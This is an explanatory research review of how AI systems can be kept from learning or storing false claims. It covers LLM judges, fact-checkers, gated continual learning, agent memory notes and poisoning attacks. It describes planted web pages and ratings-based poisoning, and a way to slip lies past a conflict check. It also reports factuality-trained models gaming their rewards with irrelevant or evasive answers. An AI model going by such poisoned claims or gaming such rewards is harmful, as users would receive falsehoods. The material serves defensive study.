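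On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, no better than chance, when the reference was replaced with a random answer of the same type. It fell from 99.1 to 77.1 percent when the replacement was wrong but plausible. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when the wrong reference matched the answer in the judge's memory, so the judges could follow the instructions when the two didn't conflict.

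GPT-5 did far better, dropping 2.3 points on the random replacements and 1.3 on the plausible ones. Reasoning before answering helped one open model, Qwen-3-30B, which dropped 13.8 points on the random replacements with its reasoning mode on and 49.3 with it off. Prompting was less dependable. A stronger instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop on the same questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

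These tests cover only question answering, and some of the random replacements were absurd, such as naming someone who had never played football as the best goalkeeper. The failure is still serious for a write gate, because a judge that has learned the Mill Street address might reject Station Road even when given the city's notice. Lee and colleagues found smaller drops for facts that change quickly, where a model's beliefs are probably weaker. Before relying on a judge, an operator could run the same test by putting false addresses into copies of the city's records and counting how often the verdict doesn't match the record.

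### How accurate current checkers are, and what they cost

Some benchmarks supply the source, so they test only how well a checker reads it. LLM-AggreFact has 29,320 claims, each with a document and a human label. Its main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing would score 50 percent. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe their company's checker, which scored 79.5 percent in November, about the same as the best published system. Its scores on the benchmark's eleven datasets ranged from 60.0 percent, on answers to experts' questions, to 90.6 percent.

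Two fast commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson used as components each accepted about 89 percent of supported claims and about 33 percent of unsupported ones. If the documents support 70 percent of the candidates, the formula for learned falsehood gives 14 percent unsupported claims among those that pass. If they support half, it gives 27 percent. A stricter rule, which accepts only claims that both models found supported with high confidence, was right 98.7 percent of the time but covered only a fifth of all claims. A gate could accept those claims and hold the rest, though the 98.7 percent also depends on the share of candidates that the documents support.

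Checking a claim is harder when the checker must also find the evidence. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 621 sentences from research reports written by AI. All the systems in the table ran on GPT-4.1. The false acceptance rates are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
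|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 23% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 20% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 78% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 44% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 24% | $1.16 |

VeriScore and SAFE check claims against search excerpts only, and they rejected most of the supported claims, often because the search had failed. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepted almost every claim. DeepFact-Eval opens the documents and runs detailed follow-up queries on them, so it costs more. Checking claims in groups lowers its overall accuracy only slightly, and Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minor. The loss looks worse for a write gate, because the false acceptance rate nearly doubles. With GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2 percent accuracy, and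 the newest models would probably do better.

The human labels behind such figures are also uncertain. Huang and colleagues gave specialists with PhD-level training claims to check in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing evidence from AI checkers, they reached 90.9 percent. The researchers also re-examined cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels of SciFact, an older benchmark, and raised DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy from 84.6 to 94.7 percent. This audit could not have lowered the score, because it skipped the cases where DeepFact-Eval agreed with the labels.

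Checking time also depends on how many steps a checker takes. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) found that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches, and about 100 seconds, to check an answer of 14 sentences. They trained a small model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass, which was 6.6 times faster. Its scores for whole answers correlated well with VeriScore's (0.80), but it gave a different verdict on 17.6 percent of single claims and missed another 15 percent. Averaging over an answer cancels out some of these differences, but a gate that writes one claim at a time does no averaging.

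Other savings seem to reduce accuracy less. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a system for checking comments in peer reviews, splits each comment into its premises and matches a single judgment by GPT-5.5 at about half the price. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes the winner of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, which ran on one graphics processor with 23 gigabytes of memory and took at most a minute per claim. A city could therefore run a checker on its own hardware, but a minute per claim is slow if every message contains several claims.

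Accuracy on real-world claims was still modest in 2025. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists systems that chose the correct label, out of AVeriTeC's four, for 41.5 to 75.2 percent of claims.

### Sources that copy one another

Several sources that agree are better evidence than one, but only if they got their information separately. Suppose a local website would report the office's move with 80 percent probability if it had happened and 10 percent if it had not. One report then multiplies the odds of a move by 8, raising a probability of 50 percent to about 89 percent. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 512, raising the probability to 99.8 percent. If two of the sites copied the third, the probability rises only to about 89 percent. GauntletScore applies this principle by counting evidence with a shared origin once. The benchmark could not test how well this works on the web, because it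 supplied one document per claim.

Conflict between search results is a poor warning sign, since only 7 of the 320 claims in Song and colleagues' sample had results that both supported and contradicted them. The web may be mostly consistent, or many pages may repeat the same information. Wikipedia can pass on mistakes in this way. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page with the claim that a film had brought its director several awards. A table showed one, and the news article cited for the claim did not support it.

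AI-written pages add to the problem because models make mistakes even when they have the source. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent when summarising a supplied document. If a second AI-written page cites the first one's mistake, a checker that finds both may count them as two sources. The same can happen with the assistant's own errors. If it gives someone the wrong address and that person posts it on a neighbourhood website, a later search will return that page as apparent outside support.

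How often this happens depends on what a search returns, which can differ from what is on the web. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) therefore measures the share of AI-written documents separately in the whole collection, in the top ten results and among the sources an answer cites. It also measures whether the results are correct, since an AI-written page can be accurate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applies an AI-text detector to samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so its findings are evidence about the archive, not about search results. Good measurements of how many search results are copies or out of date seem scarce, so an operator would have to sample the results its own checker uses.

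Outdated pages can be the hardest to catch, because they were once correct and many other pages may still give the same information. Huang and colleagues warn that a claim can match its cited source while the source itself is outdated, disputed or selectively chosen. For the housing office, ten old pages that list the Mill Street address should count for less than one dated notice of the move. A gate therefore needs to store the date and origin of its evidence with the verdict, and check again when the source changes. Someone may also plant a false page, and checking dates or counting sources will not reliably reveal it.

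### Training a model on the verdicts

Developers can use a checker's verdicts to train a model in several ways. They can sample multiple answers to each question and fine-tune the model on the one with the largest share of supported claims. They can also train the model on pairs of answers to prefer the more accurate one. In reinforcement learning, they can use the verdicts to compute a reward for each new answer.

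Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried all of these with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and VeriScore as the checker. Their full reward was

reward = *S* / (*C* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *S*) + *μW*

where *C* is the number of claims in the answer and *S* the number that the search supports. *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The constants *λ* and *μ* set how much detail and overall quality count. The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

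| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Fine-tuning on the best answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Then preference pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Or reinforcement learning, support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| The same, with a reward for detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| The same, with a reward for quality instead | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

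The model with the most supported claims gave the least useful answers, because it had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Rewarding overall quality fixed most of this but slightly reduced accuracy.

Checking took a lot of computing power, even after the researchers cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. The checker needed 32 high-end graphics processors, compared with 40 for the rest of the training. The researchers also tested the model with VeriScore, using different models to run it, and had no human check. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model writing claims that are easy to support under VeriScore.

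*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 if anything does. This avoids penalizing the model for true but obscure claims, but it also fails to penalize invented claims that no document mentions. The rule would therefore be too weak for a write gate, which should hold such claims.

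In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, training with this "binary retrieval-augmented reward" lowered the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9 to 37.5 percent. A VeriScore reward lowered it to 40.6 percent, but it also reduced the model's score on a test of general helpfulness from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 for the binary reward. Training with the binary reward reduced the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

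A model can easily avoid contradictions by saying little, and "I don't know" also earns the full reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues had to penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and when they set this penalty too low, it gave very short, uninformative answers. They also collected the evidence in advance and discarded any question with fewer than three usable documents, so the training included little on poorly documented subjects. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids live searches by preparing checklists in advance. When answers are scored one at a time, this method takes 57 seconds, compared with 198 for FActScore. For a model that keeps learning after release, evidence or checklists prepared in advance would go out of date.

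A later comparison found less consistent gains. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tested both rewards with VeriScore's combined measure, which also counts how much an answer covers:

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of claims that are supported, and *R* is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for that kind of question, capped at 1. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10, where 16 are expected, has *P* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.5 and scores about 0.62. On a scale of 0 to 100, the Llama model improved from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 65.6 and ended at 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the binary one. Luo and colleagues had to reproduce these rival methods to compare them with their own, and differences in setup may explain part of the result.

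Their own method adds the verdicts to the model's reasoning as labels. A checker marks each step as reliable or unreliable according to how many of its claims the search results support. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to rely on the reliable steps, and the model learns to produce both the labels and the revised answer. This raised the Qwen model's score to 69.1 and the Llama model's to 71.8.

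The training in these experiments mostly changes which of its beliefs a model states, with little sign that it adds new ones. After training with the binary reward, the Qwen model declined to answer 55.2 percent of questions on PopQA, a test of facts about people and things, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made it answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6 percent, compared with 20.2 before training. An assistant trained this way might stop giving out an address it was unsure of, but it would still need an update containing the new address to learn that the housing office is now on Station Road.

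## What a model learns from a stream of true and false claims

A model that takes in new addresses from its users will also receive false ones. Metales and Grabenheinrich gave small language models a stream of true and false claims, placed different checks before the training step, and measured which claims each model asserted afterwards.

### The models and the stream

The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each learned through an adapter while its original weights stayed fixed. Claims arrived in chunks of 16. After each chunk, the system trained the adapter on the claims that had passed the gate and 32 it had accepted earlier. An extra term in the training loss kept the adapted model close to the original on a set of known facts.

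Each claim gave a single detail, such as a person's birthplace or profession. The table shows the version of the stream the researchers used most, with a counterpart for the city's assistant.

| Claims in the stream | Number | What the city's assistant might hear |
|---|---|---|
| True new facts about invented people | 400 | The right name of a new clerk |
| Lies about invented people | about 85 | A wrong name for a new clerk |
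| Lies about known facts | about 85 | A false report that the housing office has moved |
| Legitimate updates of known facts | 100, in the later experiments | A true report that it has moved |

No model can have read about the invented people, so any answer it gives about them more often than chance comes from the stream. The known facts came from CounterFact, a collection that pairs real facts with plausible false alternatives. The researchers streamed the false alternative for both lies and updates, but for updates they counted it as true from then on. Lies and updates therefore have the same form in the stream, and only a source can distinguish them.

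A claim about an invented person counted as learned if the model ranked the claimed value first among the 12 to 18 possible values, which guessing would achieve about 6 percent of the time. A false alternative to a real fact counted as learned if the model preferred it to the original.

### Surprise as a reason to learn

Some recent designs use surprise to decide what a model should learn or remember. *SuRe* (2025) keeps the most surprising training samples and replays them later, so that the model forgets less. *Titans* (2025) adds a memory module that learns while the model is in use, guided by a measure of surprise. Surprise is a sensible way to find new information, since a model gains little from text it could already predict, but neither method is designed to separate true inputs from false ones.

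In the experiment, the surprise of a claim with *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) was

surprise = −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

where *p*ₜ is the probability the model gives to token *t* after reading everything before it. The gate let a claim through if its surprise exceeded 1, which for a single token means a probability below 37 percent. Suppose the city's assistant gives "Mill Street" a probability of 80 percent and "Station Road" 0.1 percent, and treat each name as one token. Mill Street then has a surprise of 0.2 and the gate skips it. Station Road has a surprise of 6.9, so the gate selects it, whether or not the office has moved.

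When surprise was the only gate on learning, the smallest model ended up asserting 84 to 93 percent of the lies in the stream, depending on how many there were. It asserted 99 to 100 percent of the lies about known facts and 68 to 86 percent of the lies about invented people.

Most of this harm comes from having no check on truth. In a control, Metales and Grabenheinrich trained the model on randomly chosen claims, as many per chunk as surprise would have selected. Lies made up about a quarter of the training claims under both methods, the same as their share of the stream. But random selection missed some lies, while selection by surprise included every lie about a known fact, because such lies are always surprising. The model asserted 99.5 percent of the lies about known facts after selection by surprise and 88.9 percent after random selection.

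The two 3-billion-parameter models gave nearly the same results. Larger models remain untested in this setting, but there is evidence that size alone offers limited protection. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 generated documents that all agreed with one false fact, mixed with ordinary web text. The model usually applied the false fact in related tasks and defended it in a debate. One version learned that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and was tested on tasks that included writing code for a smart oven. The training was less effective for blatant falsehoods. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Forty thousand documents is far more than a stream in which each claim appears twice, so this result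 does not show how quickly a large model would learn a single user's lie.

The small models' learning was also somewhat shallow. When the surprise-only learner answered freely to questions in the original wording, it stated 98 percent of the lies about known facts. When the questions were paraphrased, the models stated 3 to 37 percent of these lies, depending on the gate, and recalled even true new facts only about 40 percent of the time.

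### The judge's mistakes become the model's

Having a judge check claims before training changed the outcome far more than any method of ranking claims by novelty. With a perfect judge, the model learned 86 percent of the new facts and kept 98 percent of its old ones. With surprise alone, it learned 80 percent and kept 93 percent. To test the effect of mistakes, Metales and Grabenheinrich simulated judges that were right 60 to 90 percent of the time. Each judge always gave the same verdict on the same claim, so if it accepted a false claim once, it would accept it again.

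The table compares the percentage of learned claims that were false with the percentage the earlier formula predicts when 30 percent of candidate claims are false. It also shows the effect of adding a regression test, which undoes a round of training if the model has become worse on unrelated facts.

| Judge's accuracy | False share, formula | False share, measured | The same, with regression test | New facts learned | The same, with regression test |
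|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.0% | 60% | 46% |
| 70% | 15.5% | 15.3% | 14.7% | 67% | 40% |
| 80% | 9.7% | 9.8% | 10.2% | 71% | 63% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 80% | 79% |

The largest gap, at 90 percent accuracy, is small in absolute terms. A judge that is wrong 10 percent of the time should accept about 17 of the 171 lies in a run, and accepting three more would be enough to explain the gap.

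The results agree with the formula partly because the researchers set the judge's error rates themselves. The more informative result is that the model came to assert nearly every false claim the judge had approved and very few others. When the judge was 70 percent accurate, the model asserted 31 percent of all the false claims, almost exactly the judge's error rate. The true claims in the same training rounds did not correct the false ones, so the model ended up as reliable as its judge.

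### Why testing old knowledge did not catch lies

Metales and Grabenheinrich designed the regression test as their main safety check. After each chunk, it went through up to 200 known facts in batches of 25 and measured how far the model's preference for the true answer had weakened. It then compared how likely the results were under the ordinary drift that occurs when a model learns only true claims and under a larger, harmful drift. The system restored the previous adapter once the results were 16 times more likely under harmful drift, and kept the new one once they were about 5 times more likely under ordinary drift.

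As the table shows, the test slowed learning and left the false share almost unchanged. With the 70 percent judge, the share of lies that the model asserted fell from 31 to 20 percent, but the share of new facts it learned also fell, from 67 to 40 percent. When the test rejected a chunk, it threw out the true claims along with the lies. A lie about one office barely changes a model's answers about anything else, so a test made of unrelated facts has almost nothing to detect.

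*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, seems to conflict with this result. It trained GPT-2 and GPT-J models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. New facts that contradicted nothing left most of the old ones intact, but those that contradicted existing knowledge destroyed much of it, including facts on unrelated subjects. The results probably differ because the newer system's chunks of 16 claims each contain only a few lies. The newer system also replays earlier claims and keeps the adapter close to the original model. A regression test might therefore catch a large number of contradictions but miss a single one.

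A more targeted test might work better. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a side effect in which an unexpected word from a newly learned text turns up in unrelated answers. For instance, after learning a text that mentioned the colour vermilion, a model began to give vermilion as the colour of other things. The effect tended to be stronger the less likely the word had been before training. A test could look for this effect, but surprising true claims would cause it too. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest testing facts closely related to each incoming claim, but they did not try this.

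### Conflict with what the model already believes

Another signal compares each claim with the original model's own answer:

gap = surprise of the claim − surprise of the model's own answer

The gate held back any claim with a gap of 6 or more, which for single-token answers means that the model's own answer was at least 400 times as likely as the claimed one. In the housing-office example, the gap is 6.9 − 0.2 = 6.7, so the gate would hold the report of the move for review. The comparison has to use the model as it was before any user taught it anything. In a pilot that used the updated model, the gate held back 46 percent of true claims, because training had made the model overconfident about patterns it had just learned.

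With this check alone, which needs no judge, the model asserted 24 percent of the lies about known facts, down from nearly all of them. In the smallest model, a random lie about a known fact had a larger gap than a random true new fact 83 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. For lies about invented people, the figure was 49 percent, because the model had no belief for them to contradict.

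The gap does not detect falsehood, though. When a lie about a known fact was compared with a legitimate update, the lie had the larger gap only 53 percent of the time, and the gate held back about three quarters of each group. This follows from how the researchers made the two groups. In practice, a true report might be more plausible than a lie, and the gap could then separate them a little better. A simpler signal, the model's confidence in its own answer, separated lies from new facts about as well as the gap did, although it does not depend on the claim. Both signals mostly show whether a claim concerns something the model already knows.

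That is still useful for sorting. Placing the check before the judge cut judge calls by 43 percent, but it also held back 27 percent of true new facts, some of them because of their wording. After "The profession of X is", for example, the model strongly expected the word "a". Anyone with a copy of the model can also get around the check by submitting only lies with small gaps. About 23 percent of the known-fact lies had small enough gaps, and these got through the whole gate 4.4 times as often as an average lie.

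### What real judges refused

The simulated judges were as likely to accept a lie as to reject a truth, but real ones were far more cautious. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested two models on their own computer, the 14-billion-parameter phi4 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with a trusted source available for half of the true claims. The table shows how many claims of each kind they accepted.

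| Claim | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True new fact with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact without a source | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate update with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Legitimate update without a source | 4% | 1% |

Only 2.3 percent of what the model learned was false with phi4 as its judge, and 2.1 percent with Llama 3.2. These shares are close to the 2.5 and 2.2 percent expected from these rates. But the model learned only 19 percent of the updates with phi4 and 23 percent with Llama 3.2.

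The zeros for unsourced facts are partly due to the instructions, which required each judge to answer "True" or "False", with no option for missing evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly in an earlier test. It approved about 2 of 170 lies and rejected about half of the true claims, almost exactly those without a source.

The judge was wrong to reject these updates, because it had the source and the prompt stated that the source was correct. The judges that Lee and colleagues tested also rejected updates like these, but GPT-5 did so much less than older models, so a current judge would probably accept more updates than these two did.

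### A separate route for claims with a source

Metales and Grabenheinrich then added a way around both obstacles. If the conflict check held a claim back but a trusted source contained the same value, the system learned the claim without sending it to the judge. The system only checks whether the two values match, so no model has to weigh the source against its own memory. These results are for the smallest model, with sources for half of the claims.

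| Judge | Gate | Updates learned | New facts learned | False share of what was learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | Judge alone | 90% | 81% | 4.4% |
| | With conflict check | 24% | 60% | 3.2% |
| | With conflict check and source route | 62% | 72% | 2.4% |
| phi4 | Judge alone | 19% | 55% | 2.3% |
| | With conflict check | 7% | 40% | 1.6% |
| | With conflict check and source route | 47% | 54% | 0.9% |

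When every claim came with a source, the model with the simulated judge learned 98 percent of the updates. Changing some facts disturbs others, however, and with the source route the model kept 3 to 4 percentage points fewer of the old facts that the updates didn't change than it did with the conflict check alone.

No lies entered through the route, but only because the experiment included no sources that matched them. The researchers then planted matching sources for some of the lies about known facts. When 10 percent of these lies had sources, 4 lies per run entered through the route and the false share rose from 2.3 to 3.5 percent. When 30 percent had sources, 18 entered per run and the false share reached 6.5 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the judge alone.

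The route did worse than the judge alone because claims that take the route skip the judge. A judge that is wrong 10 percent of the time accepts about 9 of the 85 lies about known facts. Planting sources for 30 percent of these lies gave about 26 of them a source, and most of those also contradicted the model strongly enough to reach the route. If the harm grows linearly between the two tested levels, the route stops being worthwhile when about 14 percent of these lies have a planted source. A more accurate judge would lower that percentage.

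The comparison may also make the judge look better than it would be in practice, because the simulated judge's verdicts did not depend on sources, whereas a real judge that read the planted page might accept the lie too. Outdated sources did milder harm. When 30 percent of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old value, no lies got through, but the share of updates learned fell from 63 to 48 percent.

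All these sources were simulated, so the system never had to search for or interpret one. How often a real gate would encounter a planted source depends on how easily people can plant one.

### Planted pages in practice

It can be very easy to get AI tools to repeat a false claim. In February 2026, Germain, a BBC journalist, spent 20 minutes writing a page for a personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a contest that did not exist. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, though Anthropic's Claude was not. When another journalist published a rival ranking, it did not displace the original. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guessed that the original had gained support from other pages, including the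 BBC article that exposed it as false. A checker that counts mentions of a claim, without checking whether they endorse it, could also treat a debunking as support.

A research team in Gothenburg ran a longer experiment. It invented an eye condition, "bixonimania", and described it in two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024. By April, chatbots from Microsoft and Google were describing the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some scientists cited the preprints, although at least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up.

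Both falsehoods were about something that no model had already learned anything about and no reliable page discussed, much like the lies about invented people. The conflict check cannot flag such claims, and a cautious judge rejects them only until someone supplies a source.

Assistants do better when good sources exist. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a working paper which found that AI tools err more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. For the same article, reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, to ask six chatbots 30 questions about false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left the narratives unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above search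 results did worst. In *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*, Sadeghi (2026) describes a March 2025 audit in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Moscow-based network in about one of three responses. The two tests used different claims, so they do not establish a trend.

Shopping questions fit that pattern. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a study in which risky sites appeared in 4 percent of Gemini's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 15 percent of Perplexity's, with smaller brands affected most. But AI systems can also repeat false claims about famous subjects. *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (OECD, 2026) describes how DuckDuckGo's AI falsely reported the deaths of Donald Trump and JD Vance after a coordinated campaign on Reddit.

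Search companies are trying to limit this. On 15 May, Google clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

Most of these assistants were probably repeating what a search had just returned, so the error could disappear with the page. A model that had stored the claim in its weights would keep it. For this reason, Metales and Grabenheinrich recommend accepting a claim that contradicts the model only if the evidence comes from sources the person making the claim cannot influence. For the housing office, that would mean a directory that only city staff can edit.

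### False facts that arrive as ratings

A model can also learn a falsehood that no one submitted as a claim, because many providers train their models on users' ratings of answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied whether a user who can only write prompts and rate the replies could teach a model something false by consistently approving answers that contain it. They used 7-billion-parameter models and 2,000 examples, 10 percent of them from the hostile user.

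The researchers then asked the main model to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented creature. It chose the false one 5 percent of the time before training and 51 to 65 percent of the time afterwards. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the lower figure suggests that the model no longer favored the true statement but did not clearly favor the false one. For false financial news, 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the share of times the model chose the false statement from 34 to 73 percent.

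The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. For invented creatures and false news, the model went back to its original answers in all the moderate settings. In a preliminary run in which 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were hostile, 16 percent of its answers contained the falsehood.

The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60 percent, so a regression test of that kind would not have detected the attack. A gate that checks only the claims users submit would also have missed it, because a rating contains no claim. The gate would have to extract the factual claims from the answers users approve and check those before training.

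## Checking notes before they enter an agent's memory

An assistant can also remember things by storing notes, without any change to its weights. After a message or a session, a model reads the exchange and writes down what seems worth keeping, such as "Lives in Harbour Ward" or "Prefers phone calls". In a later session, the system searches these notes and puts the closest matches into the prompt. The assistant then usually sees only the notes, not the conversations they came from.

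An agent that stores a wrong note relies on it in later work. Suppose a resident tells the city's assistant, "I may move in with my sister in Harbour Ward this summer", and the assistant writes "Lives in Harbour Ward". In August the resident asks which housing officer to call, and the assistant names the officer for Harbour Ward, where the resident has never lived. If it then stores "Housing officer: Harbour Ward team", its memory contains two wrong notes that seem to confirm each other.

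*AgentMemGate* (Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari, 2026) measured how often two existing memory systems mistakenly present a user's plan as the user's current situation. In 147 test conversations, Mem0 did this for 35.2 percent of plans whose outcome was still unknown, and Graphiti for 27.3 percent. Mem0 still correctly answered 78.9 percent of the questions asked at the end of the conversations. By then many users had said how their plans turned out, which can correct the record, so testing only at the end would miss much of the problem.

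### Support in the conversation is not truth

Most checks on notes compare a note with the conversation, document or code it came from. This can catch a mistake by the model that wrote the note, but not a mistake by the person it was talking to. If a resident writes that the housing office has moved to Station Road, the conversation fully supports the note "The housing office is on Station Road", even if the office has not moved.

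How much this matters depends on the note. Residents are usually the best source on their own phone number or preferred language, so checking such a note against the conversation is nearly as good as checking whether it is true. To check a claim about the city, the gate would need another source, such as the directory. Alternatively, the note could attribute the claim to the resident: "On 3 May a resident reported that the office had moved."

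Ordinary code can do part of the comparison. In *Propose, Verify, Commit* (2026), a model proposes a note together with a quote from the message. A program checks that the quote contains the new value and that any claimed revision refers to an entry already in memory. If Alice writes "4 pm instead" about a planned review, the program lets the model store 4 pm as the new time, but not 5 pm. If Alice has the time wrong, the memory will be wrong too.

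### ConsistencyGate and its repeated question

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, start from the observation that existing filters for memory score how useful a note is likely to be. Such a filter can't distinguish "Alice graduated in 2015" from "Alice graduated in 2012", because the two notes are equally new, recent and relevant. ConsistencyGate scores support instead. It shows the model a candidate note and some evidence, and has it rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the evidence supports the note. It repeats this five times and computes

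support = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅) / 5

where each *s* is one rating. The gate stores the note if the average is at least 0.7. Ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 average 0.74, so that note would pass.

Here the agent's own model judges the notes, but it checks them against evidence from outside the model, either the source text or stored memory. This makes the check less vulnerable to the model's factual errors than one that relies on the model alone, though the model's verdict can still contradict the evidence.

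Zhang and Li tested the gate on pairs of candidate notes, one correct and one with a planted error. The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Test data | Wrong notes in memory, no gate | With the gate | Correct facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations (LoCoMo-Contam) | 50% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Shorter conversations (MSC-Contam) | 50% | 36.7% | 93% |
| Synthetic texts (MemContam) | 50% | 1.2% | 100% |

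Zhang and Li acknowledge that the synthetic result is close to a best case. It comes from five short, unambiguous source texts. A model from the same family as the judge wrote the errors, and some of them just add a clause that contradicts the rest of the note.

The conversation results are much weaker. They imply that the gate admitted 15 of 50 wrong notes in the long conversations and 22 of 41 in the shorter ones, for false acceptance rates of 30 and 54 percent. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers had put the correct version of each fact in memory beforehand. For example, the gate had to detect that "Caroline moved from Germany" conflicts with a stored note that she moved from Sweden.

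A real system would probably get fewer than half of its notes wrong. If 10 percent of candidate notes were wrong and the gate made mistakes at the same rates as in the long conversations, about 5 percent of the stored notes would be wrong, but the gate would also reject 42 percent of the correct ones. Zhang and Li attribute most of these rejections to facts that speakers implied or spread over many messages, because the prompt requires explicit support.

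A better judge helps. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, 19.0 percent of the notes admitted from long conversations were wrong, and the gate kept 68 percent of the correct ones. On the synthetic data, going from one rating to ten improved the share of correct notes by only 1 or 2 points for two models and hardly at all for the other two.

Using stored memory as evidence has the same drawback as checking against a model's old beliefs. If Caroline really moves again, the gate will tend to reject the true report because it conflicts with the stored one. These tests do not measure this drawback.

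### Notes that add something nobody said

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined notes with naturally occurring errors instead of planted ones. Their audit, DerivAudit, covers 400 unedited notes that models wrote from two collections of long conversations. Each note came with citations to the passages the model had relied on. They assessed every note twice, first using only the cited passages and then also using up to 12 related passages from earlier in the conversation.

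The citations alone did not support 42.5 percent of the notes in one collection and 51.0 percent in the other. The added passages supplied the missing support for about 60 percent of these notes, leaving 17 to 21 percent of all notes unsupported. A gate that checks only a note's own citations would tend to reject many good notes whose citations are incomplete. Models produced most of the labels, but human reviewers agreed with 96.0 percent of a sample.

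Many unsupported notes link true facts in a way the history doesn't support. For example, an agent may write "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" when the user mentioned the move in one session and the job in another, without ever connecting them. To support the note, the history must show that the user moved, got the job, and moved because of it. Splitting the note into separate claims can drop the causal claim, which is the only unsupported one here.

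One of the real notes has the same fault. In the conversations, Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, describes her friends and contacts as supportive. In the note, she is already building the academy, and they support that project.

Liu and Zhao then used three models as gates on the 391 notes with settled labels, of which 313 had support and 78 did not. The last method in the table for each model also points the judge to links such as "because" and details such as timing.

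| Judge | Evidence and method | Unsupported notes admitted | Supported notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
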